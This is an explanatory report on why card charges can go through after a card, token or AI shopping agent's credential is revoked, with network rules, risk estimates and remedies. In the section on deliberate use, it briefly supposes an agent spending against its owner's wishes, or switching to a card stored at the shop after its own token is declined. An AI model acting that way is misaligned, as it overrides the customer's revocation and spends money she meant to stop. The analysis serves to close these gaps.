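Merchants have sometimes let unwanted approvals lapse instead of reversing them, which ties up customers' money and could lead to a mistaken charge. Mastercard now charges a fee when a merchant neither clears nor fully reverses a preauthorization within 30 days, according to PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release*, a guide to network changes for merchants. The fee took effect in Europe on 1 October 2026 and was already in force elsewhere. The European rate is 0.28% for amounts of €12 or more, so an abandoned €300 approval costs €0.84. A hotel chain that abandons 10,000 of these a year would pay €8,400, which might justify fixing its booking software.

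PayPal reports that from 19 October 2026, Visa will charge acquirers in Canada $0.0195 for an ordinary domestic authorization of more than $25, and another $0.0098 if the merchant reverses it. The second fee will slightly discourage merchants from reversing approvals they don't need, but it is probably too small to stop them.

### When Visa blocks a charge at clearing

Visa can check a card's status at clearing as well, so a charge may fail even though the issuer approved the purchase. According to Marqeta's *Card Network Certifications*, Visa checks every clearing message against a list called the Account Screen Clearing File, whether or not the issuer is online, and blocks the charge if the card number is on the list. Issuers used to have to request this service, but Visa has enabled it automatically for all of them since 17 April 2026, though they can still turn it off.

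The list covers cards that the issuer has reported as lost, stolen or closed, invalid numbers, and some other cards that the merchant should keep if presented. It leaves out expired cards and cards marked with the general code "Do Not Honor". An issuer has little reason to report a mislaid card as stolen, so a temporary freeze probably doesn't block earlier charges.

Marqeta doesn't mention an exemption for purchases that the issuer approved before it listed the card. If Visa has no such exemption, a customer could order an $80 kettle on Monday morning and report her card stolen at noon, and Visa would block the shop's charge on Wednesday. The shop would have followed the rules and shipped the kettle, but would have to ask her for the money another way. Visa may have a way to avoid this that Marqeta doesn't describe.

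Visa also tries to keep good cards off the list, so it may downgrade an entry if the issuer approves a purchase on the card after listing it. A downgraded entry no longer blocks clearing. *Visa Introduces ASAF Downgrade Processing Fee*, published by the payment processor Corepay, dates this practice to August 2024 and says that issuers have paid a fee for it since October 2025. An issuer that wants the block to last must therefore decline new purchases on the card.

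Visa charges $0.05 a month for each card on the clearing list, or $0.60 a year. Preventing one fraudulent $60 charge would pay for listing 100 cards for a year. The saving is less clear when the blocked charge is for something the cardholder bought, because the block then only moves the loss from the issuer to the merchant.

### Subscriptions, instalments and late fees

A merchant-initiated charge is one the merchant submits under an earlier agreement, without the customer taking part at the time. A streaming service that charges $15 on the first of each month normally requests a new authorization each time. If the cardholder suspended her card on 2 November and it is still suspended on 1 December, the issuer can decline the December charge, even though it approved the same charge in October.

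Whether a charge is declined depends partly on the bank. Some banks let recurring payments through on a card the customer has frozen in an app, so that someone who has mislaid her card doesn't lose her phone contract. A $15 charge on a frozen card may therefore result from the bank's policy rather than an outdated record.

Fees added after the original transaction usually need a new authorization. Suppose a cardholder returned a rental car on Saturday and suspended her card on Monday, and three weeks later the rental firm received a $50 parking fine from her trip. If the firm's earlier approval doesn't cover the fine, it has to request another from the issuer. The issuer can decline because the card is suspended, but she presumably still owes the firm $50 under the rental agreement.

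If a shop sells a $1,200 sofa in twelve monthly instalments of $100 and requests a new authorization for each, suspending the card can stop the remaining payments. But Mastercard also lets merchants use a preauthorization for instalment plans that they or their acquirers finance, and it puts no time limit on the merchant's protection against chargebacks for missing authorization on those plans. If the preauthorization covers the whole $1,200 and the cardholder suspends her card after the first payment, the remaining $1,100 can still arrive over the next eleven months. Mastercard's general 30-day limit for presenting charges doesn't repeat this exception, so it is less clear whether an issuer could return a later instalment for being late.

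Mastercard is also changing how issuers connect these charges to the agreement behind them. Merchants must save the transaction link identifier from the purchase in which the customer first stored the card and attach it to each later charge. Very Good Security, which stores card data for merchants, reports that enforcement begins on 23 October 2026 and that issuers may decline more charges that lack the identifier. PayPal says merchants must comply by 1 December. Both say Mastercard will begin imposing penalties on 31 January 2027.

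An agreement's identifier doesn't show that the agreement is still in force. A gym can attach the correct identifier to a charge for a membership that the customer has cancelled. But if the issuer kept a record of which agreements she had revoked, it could use the identifier to decline charges under that membership without affecting her other payments.

### Why a new card number may not end a subscription

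Subscription charges can continue after a card is replaced because account updater services give merchants the new details. Customers often expect the charges to stop, since they gave the merchant only the old number. When an issuer replaces a card, it sends the old and new numbers to the service. Merchants, usually through their acquirers, ask the service about the cards they have stored and receive the new number, a new expiry date or a notice that the account has closed.

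Merchants can send a batch of stored card numbers to Visa's service, Visa Account Updater. Visa recommends doing this before refunds as well, because an issuer may decline a refund to a card it has replaced.

Suppose the cardholder cancels her card number on 2 November and the issuer replaces it the next day. The streaming service asks for updated card details on 30 November and receives the new number. On 1 December it requests $15 using that number, and the issuer approves because the new card is active. The subscription continues at $180 a year, even though the old number is still cancelled.

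Stored tokens can have the same effect without the merchant updating anything, because the token service links the merchant's existing token to the new card number. PYMNTS's *Mastercard*, an article on how merchants keep stored cards current, quotes the network as saying that merchants with tokens see approval rates rise by 3% to 6%, largely because the details stay up to date. Some of that increase presumably comes from subscriptions that would otherwise have ended when a card expired, including some that customers had forgotten.

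Merchants' standard fees also increasingly cover updates. In June 2026, Visa stopped charging separately for its updater on online purchases in Canada and included it in a general authorization fee. PayPal expects the same change in the European Union in April 2027 and notes that the United States and the Asia-Pacific region already have a similar fee. A merchant that pays the fee whether or not it uses the updater has little reason to go without it.

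A service that sends merchants the new card number helps most customers, who would otherwise have to enter it at every merchant after losing a card. But if a thief has used the stolen number to open a subscription, the service could also send the new number to that merchant, and the charges would resume on the replacement card. An issuer can reduce this risk by withholding the update after fraud, but doing so also interrupts the customer's own subscriptions. It could instead ask the customer which recent recurring merchants she recognizes.

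### Stopping one merchant's charges

A stop-payment order is usually a better way to end a subscription than a new card number, because it applies to the merchant rather than the card. The customer asks her bank to refuse payments to a particular merchant, and the bank or the network declines later requests that match. Visa's rules include a section on its Stop Payment Service.

Visa's response codes for these declines show how much the customer has revoked:

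- **R0** stops a single payment.
- **R1** revokes permission for a series of payments to a merchant.
- **R3** revokes permission for all such payments.

After a decline for insufficient funds, merchants often retry a few days later, perhaps just after payday. A merchant that receives a revocation code has no reason to retry, because the customer has withdrawn her permission and a higher balance won't restore it.

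The stop-payment order must identify the merchant correctly. A gym might use one name for its monthly fee and another, through a different acquirer, for its annual charge. If the bank enters only the first, the annual charge could still go through. The bank must also apply the order to any replacement card. Otherwise, an account updater could give the gym a new number that the order doesn't cover. *Bulletins*, a list of notices from the payment processor TabaPay, includes one from February 2026 on Visa's stop-payment services and zero-amount authorization messages. The notice's title suggests that a stop order may also affect the requests merchants use to check a stored card, but it doesn't show how.

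A stop-payment order doesn't cancel the contract. If the customer has eight months left on a one-year gym membership at $40 a month, the gym may still claim $320 from her. Cancelling with the gym doesn't update the bank's records, so if the gym later charges her by mistake, the issuer will probably approve the payment. A customer who wants to be sure can cancel with the gym and also place a stop-payment order.

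### Tokens that a cardholder deletes from a phone

A Mastercard change on 16 October 2026 will lead to more approvals of charges on tokens that cardholders have deleted from their phones. Mastercard is requiring the companies that process payments for issuers to "keep authorizing certain transactions" on these tokens, according to a 28 September entry in Marqeta's *Upcoming Release Announcements*. Marqeta itself currently terminates a token as soon as the cardholder deactivates it in the wallet, and declines charges made with it.

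It isn't clear which transactions the new rule includes. Marqeta's August summary mentions both merchant-initiated and cardholder-initiated charges. Including merchant-initiated charges is easy to explain, because someone who subscribed to a newspaper by paying with her phone may later buy a new phone and delete the card from the old one without meaning to cancel the subscription.

The second group is harder to explain, since a person can't tap a phone to pay with a card that is no longer on it. It might include orders the cardholder placed before deleting the token, such as a pre-ordered game, where the shop requests another authorization later.

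"Keep authorizing" probably means that the issuer will no longer decline a charge just because the token was deleted. The issuer could still decline it because the account is frozen or has no money in it. If that is right, the bank's own controls still work, and a customer who wants to stop all charges should suspend the card in her bank's app. Removing it from the phone would only stop new purchases with the phone.

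### Charges without a valid approval

Suppose the furniture shop ships the $60 shelf on 10 December and presents the charge without asking for a new authorization. By then, Mastercard treats the amount approved on 2 November as zero, so the issuer can send the charge back for missing authorization. The issuer can generally do the same if the shop asked for a new authorization, was declined and presented the charge anyway. The shop also risks a separate chargeback for presenting the 10 December charge late.

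The charge may post to the account first, so the issuer has to notice the problem and use this right. An issuer that automatically compares every charge with its open approvals can find the charge for the shelf at once. One that waits for customers to complain will miss some of these charges, and a customer who recognizes the shop's name may not complain.

American Express will extend its version of this chargeback on 16 October 2026, according to Marqeta. Issuers will be able to use it to recover losses when the merchant type in the charge differs from the type in the authorization request, such as when a merchant requests approval as a grocer and then submits the charge as a jeweller.

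These chargebacks determine which bank or merchant bears the loss, not whether the customer owes the money. If she ordered the shelf and it arrived, she still owes the shop $60 even after the issuer sends the charge back, and the shop can ask her to pay with another card.

### Which late charges are failures of revocation

A revocation fails if someone accepts a new payment that it should have stopped. By that standard, most charges that arrive after a revocation aren't failures, because the cardholder agreed to them earlier or the merchant has another valid claim.

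| Charge that arrives after revocation | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| The chair she ordered before suspending her card | A debt to the shop |
| A chair that a thief ordered before the suspension | Fraud, but not a revocation failure |
| A parking fine from her rental car, which the issuer declines | A debt, which the rental firm must collect another way |
| A subscription she still uses, charged to her new card number | A debt |
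| A thief's subscription, charged to her new card number | A revocation failure |
| A payment to a gym that she told her bank to stop | A revocation failure, even if she still owes the gym |
| The shelf, presented after the approval expired | A breach of the network's rules, but still a debt if the shelf arrived |
| A purchase that a chip approved offline after the suspension | A revocation failure |

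A purchase that the network approved in stand-in processing after the suspension would also be a revocation failure.

Charges on deleted tokens are harder to classify because the classification depends on why the cardholder deleted the token. If she was replacing her phone, she still owes a $15 newspaper charge that arrives the next month. If she deleted the token because she thought that would end the subscription, she meant it as a revocation, and it failed. The issuer receives the same notice in both cases, so it can't tell them apart without asking her.

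## Which of these paths an AI agent's purchases can reach

An AI shopping agent is software, so it can't put a plastic card in a terminal or have a chip approve a purchase offline. Several other routes don't need a physical card. If the issuer's computers are down, the network can decide on an agent's purchase in stand-in processing, and a merchant can submit a charge days after the customer has revoked the agent's credential.

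How well revocation works for an agent depends mainly on where the revocation is recorded, which depends on how the agent pays. The agent may use a token that a card network issued for it, enter a card number at checkout, or use a card that the customer has stored with a shop.

### Tokens that card networks issue for agents

Visa and Mastercard both have programs that issue payment tokens for agents. Mastercard (2025) announced its program, Agent Pay, in April 2025 and requires agents to register before they can pay. Visa's program is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. According to Visa's guide for developers, a purchase works roughly like this:

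1. The customer adds her card in the agent's app, and her bank may check her identity.
2. Visa's token service issues a token for the agent to use.
3. The customer approves an instruction to buy something, normally with a passkey, which is a login key tied to her phone or computer.
4. The agent asks Visa for payment credentials for that purchase.
5. The agent gives the credentials to the shop, which requests authorization.

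A shop may not need a special system to accept an agent's purchase. Visa lists guest checkout, key entry, a web form and the merchant's own software interface as ways for an agent to submit its credentials. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), describes in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* an agent token formatted to fit the normal card fields of a checkout form. An agent's purchase therefore reaches the issuer by much the same route as any other online order.

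Step 4 creates an extra chance to stop a purchase. If the customer cancels the instruction at noon, Visa can refuse to supply credentials at 12:10. It is harder to tell what happens if the agent obtained them at 11:55 and hasn't used them yet. Basis Theory, which supplies agents with credentials from both networks' programs, can't void a credential after issuing it, according to its *Agentic Payments*. If the customer removes her card, Basis Theory cancels all the spending permissions backed by that card and issues no more credentials. *Agentic Payments* doesn't explain whether credentials already issued stop working. Each is limited to one merchant, an amount and an expiry time, so at worst the agent could probably complete a purchase she had approved earlier.

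Several parties can suspend an agent token, and the network's token record should show the suspension. Eco, a payments company, writes that a customer can revoke a Mastercard agent in her bank's app and that the next purchase then fails. Bank staff can also suspend tokens. Under the procedure in Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management*, an employee looks up the card, gets a list of all its tokens and suspends the ones the customer wants to stop. Visa also gives companies that run agents a way to manage their tokens.

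Some banks may not be able to suspend a single token. SoFi Tech Solutions lets banks do this only by special arrangement, and only for Mastercard, according to its *Token Lifecycle Management*. A bank without this control might have to freeze the customer's whole card to stop her agent. Whether the freeze also changes the token record depends on the bank's systems. On Mastercard's own processing service, a change in the card's status automatically carries over to every linked token, according to Mastercard's *Change a Token Status*. Other processors may leave the tokens active and rely on the issuer to decline each purchase, which works only while the issuer can respond.

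Issuers can recognize purchases made through Agent Pay because Mastercard's payment messages have included an identifier for them since 17 April 2026. In SoFi Tech Solutions' version of the data, the identifier is program number 08. Issuers can also see which agent or wallet was involved.

Visa registers the company behind an agent's tokens with the type "AI_AGENT". Since October 2025, it has also told issuers when a newly registered company requests tokens. In June 2026, Visa announced that tokens would carry more data about who is paying, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Launches AI and Stablecoin Tools to Power Agentic Commerce* (2026). An issuer should therefore often be able to tell that a Visa token is being used by an agent, but perhaps not always which agent. Some agents connect through an intermediary that has one registration for many agents, so the registration number alone would identify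 only the intermediary.

### Card numbers entered at checkout

An agent can also type in an ordinary card number, as a person would. The issuer records a suspension in its own account system. If the customer has given the agent her everyday card number, the issuer can't block the agent's purchases without also blocking hers.

A virtual card, a card number with no plastic card, avoids this problem. A company can create one for each agent and deactivate it when the agent no longer needs it. Stripe, a payments company that runs card programs for businesses, declines purchases on inactive cards. The company that created the card knows which agent uses it, but an ordinary authorization request doesn't show that an agent entered the number.

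Stripe can also send each purchase to the business's server for approval, which adds another place where a suspension might be recorded. If the business marks an agent as suspended in its own database but leaves the agent's card active at Stripe, the suspension has an effect only if Stripe checks with the business's server before deciding.

### Cards already stored with a merchant

Suppose a customer lets an agent log in to her account at an online grocer, where her card is already stored. The agent can order food without seeing the card number. If she later suspends the agent's own token, the agent can still order from the grocer, because the grocer uses a different credential.

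To stop these orders, she can remove the card from her account or end the agent's access to the account. The issuer can suspend the grocer's token, and the grocer's payment company may be able to as well. Mattilda Payments, for example, lets merchants suspend stored Visa tokens, which changes the network's record and notifies the issuer.

A purchase might still go through after a token is suspended if the merchant's payment company has also kept the card number. IXOPAY's *Common Network Tokenization Errors* explains that a merchant can continue with the card number when a token is unavailable. Its examples are mostly cards that never got a token, so IXOPAY may treat suspended tokens differently. If it doesn't, the issuer would receive a request on a card that is still active and would have little reason to decline it.

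The issuer normally can't tell that an agent is buying. For example, a stored-card purchase from a grocer the customer has used for years looks the same to the issuer whether the customer or her software placed the order.

Digital Commerce 360 reports that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants recognize approved agents and the customers behind them, and Mastercard has a similar framework. Like a chip's cryptogram, an agent's valid signature is good evidence of who is buying but doesn't show that the card is still active.

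### The five paths, one at a time

An agent's purchases can reach **stand-in processing** with any of these credentials, without the agent doing anything unusual. Stand-in processing handles purchases both online and in shops.

Whether a suspension holds depends on the records the network checks. If the customer suspended the agent's token, the token service should reject it before stand-in processing begins. A Checkout.com help page, *Can I use a declined network token for authorization?*, supports this by attributing the token provider's declines to suspended, deactivated or invalid tokens, but it doesn't discuss outages. *Visa response code reclassification*, a notice from the same company (Yemi-Olatunji, 2026), warns merchants that they will never get approval on a token the issuer has deleted after fraud. It is less useful here because the declines it describes come from issuers.

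If an agent pays with a card number, the suspension has to be in the exception file for the network to decline the purchase on the issuer's behalf. Virtual cards have the same problem. Stripe (2024) began creating records of purchases that the card network had decided, including ones it approved, because Stripe was unavailable. A virtual card that a firm deactivated just before such an outage could therefore still work, unless the network also had a record that it was inactive.

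**Floor limits** matter much less to agents, because an online shop normally requests authorization for every order. The exception is a U.S. seller that groups very small purchases under one approval of up to $15. An agent whose card is suspended mid-session could apparently keep buying $1 articles until it has spent the approved amount.

Such purchases may become more common. Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June for frequent automated payments, some worth only a fraction of a cent. Checking the card with the issuer for each one could cost more than the payment. In its announcement, Mastercard promises enforced spending limits but doesn't explain how often anyone checks whether the credential is still active. The frequency of those checks would determine how much an agent could spend after a suspension.

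**Offline chip approval** requires the key inside the card's chip and often a PIN, so software alone can't get it. An agent that must get new credentials from Visa for each purchase also can't pay without a connection.

**Deferred authorization** matters only if the seller delivers before it receives the authorization response. A seller that delivers game codes while its payment processor is down might not be paid, because an agent can redeem a code within seconds. An agent that can start an electric vehicle charging session could also leave the merchant unpaid if the merchant requests authorization afterwards.

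Agent tokens with an expiry time may make this worse for merchants. If a token is valid for 30 minutes and the shop sends its request an hour late, the issuer or network may decline it even though the customer never revoked anything.

Any agent's purchase can lead to a **charge that arrives later**. In the first live test of one Visa program for banks, an agent bought a book with a credential that Banco Santander had issued in Spain. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*, the purchase went through authorization and settlement like any other. If the customer had suspended the credential after the approval, the bookshop would still have had a claim to the money.

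A company that gives agents virtual cards can also be charged after it deactivates the cards. Stripe explains in *Issuing*, a help page on reversals, that only the merchant can cancel a pending authorization. Most merchants have 7 days to collect, while hotels, airlines and car rental companies have 31. In rare cases, a charge arrives even after Stripe has released the money. A company that deactivates its agents' cards could therefore still be paying for their hotel bookings a month later.

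Whether a subscription or other merchant-initiated charge can continue after revocation depends on the credential used. A token that covers a single purchase shouldn't work for a second month. Mastercard also intends agent tokens for recurring payments (Fourez and Haymond, 2025, *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*), and suspending one of those should stop the next charge. But if the agent subscribed with the customer's stored card, suspending the agent's token won't stop the subscription, and even a new card number may not.

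In the table below, "reachable" means an agent's purchase can take the path without a person's help. "Conditional" means whether it can do so depends on the type of seller or how the agent's payments are set up.

| Path | Agent token | Card number entered at checkout | Card stored with a merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in processing | Reachable, but suspending the token should block it | Reachable, unless the card is on the exception file | Reachable, unless the network's records show the suspension |
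| Floor limit | Conditional: very small purchases that a seller combines | Conditional: same reason | Conditional: same reason |
| Offline chip approval | Unreachable: no chip | Unreachable: no chip | Unreachable: no chip |
| Deferred authorization | Conditional: the seller delivers before it gets an answer | Conditional: same reason | Conditional: same reason |
| Clearing of an earlier approval | Reachable: no new decision | Reachable: no new decision | Reachable: no new decision |
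| Merchant-initiated charges | Conditional: the token allows repeat payments | Reachable, but normally needs a new approval | Reachable, but normally needs a new approval |

### When a person carries out the agent's instructions

An agent's purchase can get offline chip approval if a person makes it with a physical card. Suppose an agent running a company's office tells an employee to buy coffee with the company card. The company suspended the card an hour ago, but the supermarket has lost its connection. If the card allows offline purchases and the employee knows the PIN, the chip can still approve the purchase.

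In this case the agent has only sent a message. The employee holds the credential, so the exposure is the same as if a manager had asked for the coffee. Suspending the agent's token wouldn't have prevented the purchase, because nobody used it. A company that wants to stop an agent from spending therefore also has to tell the employees who take instructions from it to stop buying things for it.

A phone wallet is similar. The phone has its own token, and someone normally has to hold it to a reader. An agent running on the phone could suggest doing this but can't do it by itself. If a person holds the phone to the reader, it can open a metro gate before the issuer answers, or pay at a Danish supermarket that has lost its connection.

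When a bank removes a token from a phone, Mastercard lets it delete the token from the phone alone or from the token service as well. If the bank deletes it only from the phone, the token remains active on Mastercard's platform. A customer who no longer wants her shopping agent to make purchases probably wants the token deleted from both.

### How rare events add up over many credentials

For a single revoked credential, the chance of approval in stand-in processing is small. It is roughly:

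chance of approval = chance the issuer is unreachable × chance the suspension is missing from the network's records × chance the network approves

Suppose each revoked credential is used for one attempted purchase, the issuer is unreachable 0.1% of the time, and half of all suspensions are missing from the network's records. These three figures are guesses. Suppose also that when the issuer is unreachable and the suspension is missing, the network approves 93% of purchases, which is the average rate Visa found for issuers. The chance that a revoked credential is accepted this way is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.93, or about 1 in 2,150.

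If *p* is that chance and there are *n* credentials, the expected number of approvals is *n* × *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Revoked credentials | Expected approvals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | Almost certain |

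A customer with one agent can mostly ignore this risk. A company that retires 10,000 agent credentials a year can expect a few purchases to get through, but five purchases of $60 total only $300. Even the million credentials in the last row would lead to only $27,900 in purchases.

However, the attempts may be related. If all 10,000 credentials come from one issuer and the agents all try to buy at midnight, the expected number of approvals is still 4.7, but there is now a 99.9% chance that no purchases go through and a 0.1% chance that about 4,650 do, at a cost of $279,000. Agents are more likely than people to buy at the same time, because many copies of an agent can follow the same schedule.

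The worst case is a mass suspension during an outage. Suppose a firm discovers, during a three-hour outage of the issuer's computers, that someone has taken control of its 10,000 shopping agents. The firm suspends them, but the suspensions can't reach the exception file. If 20% of the agents each try to make one $60 purchase before the issuer recovers, and the network approves 93% of those purchases, 1,860 go through, for a total of $111,600. The issuer's limits for stand-in processing help little because they apply per account, and most of these accounts have only one purchase.

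With agent tokens, far fewer purchases could get through here, because the token service may be working when the issuer isn't. If the firm can still reach the service and suspends ten tokens a second, all 10,000 would be suspended in about 17 minutes, and the average token would stay active for about eight. If the attempts are spread evenly over the three hours, about 86 purchases, totaling roughly $5,200, would get through before their tokens were suspended. This depends on the token service rejecting suspended tokens throughout the outage, which the networks haven't clearly documented.

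The two events may also have the same cause. A cyberattack could take down an issuer and lead it to suspend thousands of credentials on the same day, in which case the 0.1% used above would be far too low.

Some outages cause declines rather than approvals. Pulsetic's *Stripe Status · History · Incident #5650* (2026), a copy of a status notice, records a 55-minute failure of Stripe's card-issuing service on 17 July 2026. Businesses stopped receiving requests to approve purchases, and their cards were declined. This was bad for agents with valid cards, but it also kept revoked cards from working for those purchases.

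### Deliberate use and payments that simply go through

Most purchases on revoked agent credentials would probably be accidents. Suppose an agent orders printer ink on the first of every month. Its owner suspends its card on 31 October, but nobody tells the agent. The 1 November order arrives during an outage at the issuer, and the network approves it. The agent has followed its last instruction, and it can't normally tell from the shop's reply whether the issuer or the network made the decision.

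A late charge requires even less from the agent, which could be switched off by the time a hotel collects payment for a booking the agent made earlier.

Deliberate use means that someone knows the credential is revoked and tries to spend with it anyway. This could be a thief, a dishonest employee or, in principle, an agent acting against its owner's wishes. Because these attempts don't come at random times, the 0.1% chance of an outage protects the owner much less against someone prepared to keep trying than against an agent with a monthly ink order. Limits on the amount and number of purchases still apply to both.

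If an agent's token is declined, the agent might complete the order with a card stored in the customer's account at the shop, simply because its task was to buy groceries and it had another way to pay. The card system has worked correctly, since nobody revoked the stored card, but the customer probably thought she had stopped the agent from spending. For most people, this seems more likely than a bank outage to lead to an unwanted purchase, since it can happen on any day.

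### Whether it has happened

Visa's and Mastercard's descriptions of their agent programs, the processors' guides and PYMNTS's articles on agent payments contain no reports of a revoked agent credential being accepted. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The networks write their program descriptions to attract customers, and a news article about a launch is unlikely to mention a $60 loss. A bank could also have a record of a case in its dispute files that no one outside the bank knows about.

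Agent payments are also new. Mastercard expected to enable all its U.S. cardholders for Agent Pay by mid-November 2025, and issuers have been able to identify those purchases by the new identifier only since April 2026. Before that, a bank could have paid for an agent's purchase on a suspended card and recorded it as an ordinary online order.

The networks advertise fast revocation. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* describes "instant revocation" as important when something goes wrong with an agent, and Eco writes that revocation works in real time. Neither gives a measured delay between a customer revoking access in the app and the first refused purchase.

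Issuers could search their own data for purchases that carry an agent identifier, took place after the suspension, and were approved by the network on the issuer's behalf. This search would miss agents that pay with ordinary card numbers or stored cards, because their purchases carry no such identifier.

Old records can also be misleading. When the network approved a purchase during an outage, Stripe at first recorded the reason as "card_active", the wording a business would expect for a normal approval. Stripe (2025) later added a separate reason, "network_fallback". A business's earlier records could therefore show that a purchase on a card it had deactivated was approved because the card was active.

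## Ways to close the paths and what they cost

An issuer can close some of these paths with services the networks already offer. Closing others requires a change to the networks' rules or help from merchants.

| Remedy | What it closes | Who must act | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record every suspension at the network and token service | Stand-in approval of suspended credentials | Issuer | Yes |
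| Decline agents' purchases while the issuer is unreachable | Stand-in and fallback approval for agents | Network and issuer | Mostly not |
| Issue online-only credentials | Floor limits and offline chip approval | Issuer | Yes, for chips |
| Restrict each token to one merchant, amount and short period | Nothing completely, but it caps most losses | Network and agent company | Yes, in some agent programs |
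| Cancel open approvals on suspension | Late charges | Merchant | Only if the merchant agrees |
| Cancel agreements with merchants | Merchant-initiated charges | Issuer | Yes |
| Withhold new card details from merchants | Subscriptions that move to a new card number | Issuer | Yes |

### Recording suspensions outside the bank

The cheapest remedy is for the issuer to send each suspension to the network as soon as it updates its own system. According to Marqeta, Visa declines new purchases on any listed card during stand-in processing. Cards with the general code "Do Not Honor" stay off Visa's clearing list, so their earlier charges still clear.

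The general code therefore suits a temporary freeze. In the running example, Visa would decline the $60 headphone purchase during the outage, and the shop that sold the kettle could still collect its $80.

This should cost very little. Even if a bank listed 20,000 frozen cards as stolen, Visa would charge only $1,000 a month for the clearing list.

An issuer can also ask Visa to check the list on every purchase, even when the issuer is online. This would help if the bank's app had recorded a freeze but its authorization system hadn't. However, if the customer unfreezes her card and the bank doesn't update the list, Visa will decline her purchases all the time instead of only during outages.

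A token's suspension should be recorded in the token service. Requests on a deactivated token fail before they reach the issuer, according to Visa's *New Deferred Authorization Message Reason Code for Token Transactions* (2020). An issuer outage therefore shouldn't affect the refusal. Visa probably treats suspended tokens the same way, though its notice covers only deactivated ones.

Visa makes an exception for public transport. Since April 2020 it has marked transit agencies' late requests on deactivated tokens. Issuers must not decline these requests outright, because the token may have been active when the rider tapped. Agencies have up to 96 hours to send the requests.

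One gap remains when the customer requests a suspension during an outage, because her bank may be unable to pass it on to the token service. She may be able to reach the service another way. The company that runs her agent can manage the agent's tokens in Visa's program, and some payment software companies, such as Gr4vy, let a merchant suspend the token for a stored card.

Banks could also show customers more clearly what a freeze has done so far. Mastercard sends the issuer a success message once it has suspended a token. A bank's app could wait for that message, and for the network's confirmation, before it shows the card as fully frozen. If the confirmations didn't arrive, the customer would know to try the agent's app as well.

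### Declining agents' purchases when the issuer can't answer

A network could also decline every agent purchase while the issuer is unreachable, whether or not anyone has suspended the credential. This would protect customers whose suspensions hadn't reached the network, but it would decline many more purchases on valid credentials.

Most issuers can't do this under Mastercard's minimum stand-in limits. Visa issuers seem to have more freedom. They set their own stand-in parameters, according to *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, an article in the payments trade publication Nilson Report, but it isn't clear whether those parameters can single out agents' tokens.

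The same policy would have to cover Mastercard's X-Code processing, the fallback for when both the issuer's system and stand-in processing fail. Otherwise an agent's purchase would be more likely to go through when both had failed than when only the issuer's system had.

A company that issues cards through a processor may be able to have purchases declined when its system doesn't respond, without the network's help. *Stand-in Processing*, a guide from the card processor Paymentology, describes a basic option in which the processor declines a purchase if the company's system doesn't answer in time. Because the processor replies to the network, the network doesn't need to make the decision itself.

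An instruction at the processor to decline agents' purchases has no effect if the network can't reach the processor. In October 2025, a change by Visa stopped its North American traffic from reaching the processor Marqeta, and more purchases went to stand-in processing until Visa reversed the change, according to Marqeta's *STIPs on the Visa Network* (2025).

### Mastercard's On-Demand Decisioning

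In September 2025, Mastercard announced On-Demand Decisioning, a service that runs an issuer's own rules on Mastercard's network. It planned to make the service available by 1 October everywhere except India. An issuer can choose between two arrangements:

- Mastercard answers purchase requests on the issuer's behalf.
- The issuer answers first, and Mastercard reviews the answer and can change it before the merchant receives it.

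Only the first could work during an outage, since the second needs an answer from the issuer.

Mastercard hasn't clearly confirmed that On-Demand Decisioning works when the issuer is unavailable. Its product page, *On-Demand Decisioning*, offers to decide purchases "at any time" and lists load balancing at busy times as one use. Load balancing presumably means answering some requests so that the issuer's computers don't have to, which suggests that the rules can run without the issuer. However, the page doesn't list outages among the uses. *Payment resiliency*, Mastercard's overview of its services, offers stand-in processing for disruptions and On-Demand Decisioning for issuers that want purchases decided by their own rules.

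On-Demand Decisioning can therefore probably run during an issuer outage, but an issuer should ask Mastercard which service takes priority and whether the minimum stand-in limits still apply before relying on it. If the limits do apply, a rule to decline agents' purchases might not work during an outage.

Mastercard also lists a use for data values that the issuer's own system can't yet handle, which is to apply rules to them on the issuer's behalf. The identifier for Agent Pay purchases is only a few months old, so this could help an issuer whose system doesn't support it yet. A rule to decline all purchases with that identifier should be simple. To decline only purchases by one customer's suspended agent, the issuer would still have to tell Mastercard about the suspension.

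Mastercard calls the service the first of its kind, but Visa also appears to apply issuers' rules on its network. *Stand-in Details*, a list of Visa reason codes from the payment processor Fiserv, has one code for purchases declined by "Real-Time Decision" processing and another for those declined by "Consumer Transaction Controls". If those controls include a customer's freeze, Visa would already have the freeze when the issuer's systems went down.

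### Credentials that always go online

An online-only credential needs an authorization for every purchase. An issuer can make a plastic card online-only by leaving out the chip's offline function. This closes the offline path completely, but the customer can't buy food with that card when a shop loses its connection, unless the shop accepts the payment at its own risk.

The network can still approve a purchase on an online-only card without the issuer during an outage, because stand-in approval is also an online authorization.

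Agent tokens have no chip, so for them the main effect would be on very small purchases that a seller combines under one approval. Suppose an authorization request costs 2 cents and an agent buys articles at $1 each:

| Approval covers | Most the agent can spend after a suspension | Cost of requests, as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| One article | $0 | 2% |
| $5 of articles | $4 | 0.4% |
| $15 of articles | $14 | 0.13% |

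The middle column assumes that the customer suspends the agent after it has bought the first article. An approval of $5 seems a reasonable compromise, because few customers would mind losing $4 and the seller still avoids most of the requests.

Automated payments between machines raise the same problem on a larger scale. Agent Pay for Machines (Mastercard, 2026) offers sellers guaranteed settlement for frequent, low-value payments. A guarantee would be worth little if a later suspension could cancel it, so the amount guaranteed in advance is probably the most the issuer could lose. Smaller guarantees would reduce the possible loss but require more frequent checks.

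An online-only credential also can't prevent deferred authorization, since a seller can still release a game code before it asks for approval.

### Tokens for one merchant and one amount

Narrow tokens limit what someone can spend when a suspension fails. In Visa's agent program, the agent gets credentials for a particular merchant and amount, and Visa checks that the merchant's request matches them. If a suspended agent still holds credentials for buying $60 headphones, those credentials should not work for $300 of gift cards at another shop.

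To make this check, Visa has to recognize the merchant. The agent and the shop's acquirer may use different names for the same shop, so Visa notes that it needs a way to link the two. If the match is too strict, Visa will decline good purchases, and if it is too loose, the credentials will work at the wrong shops.

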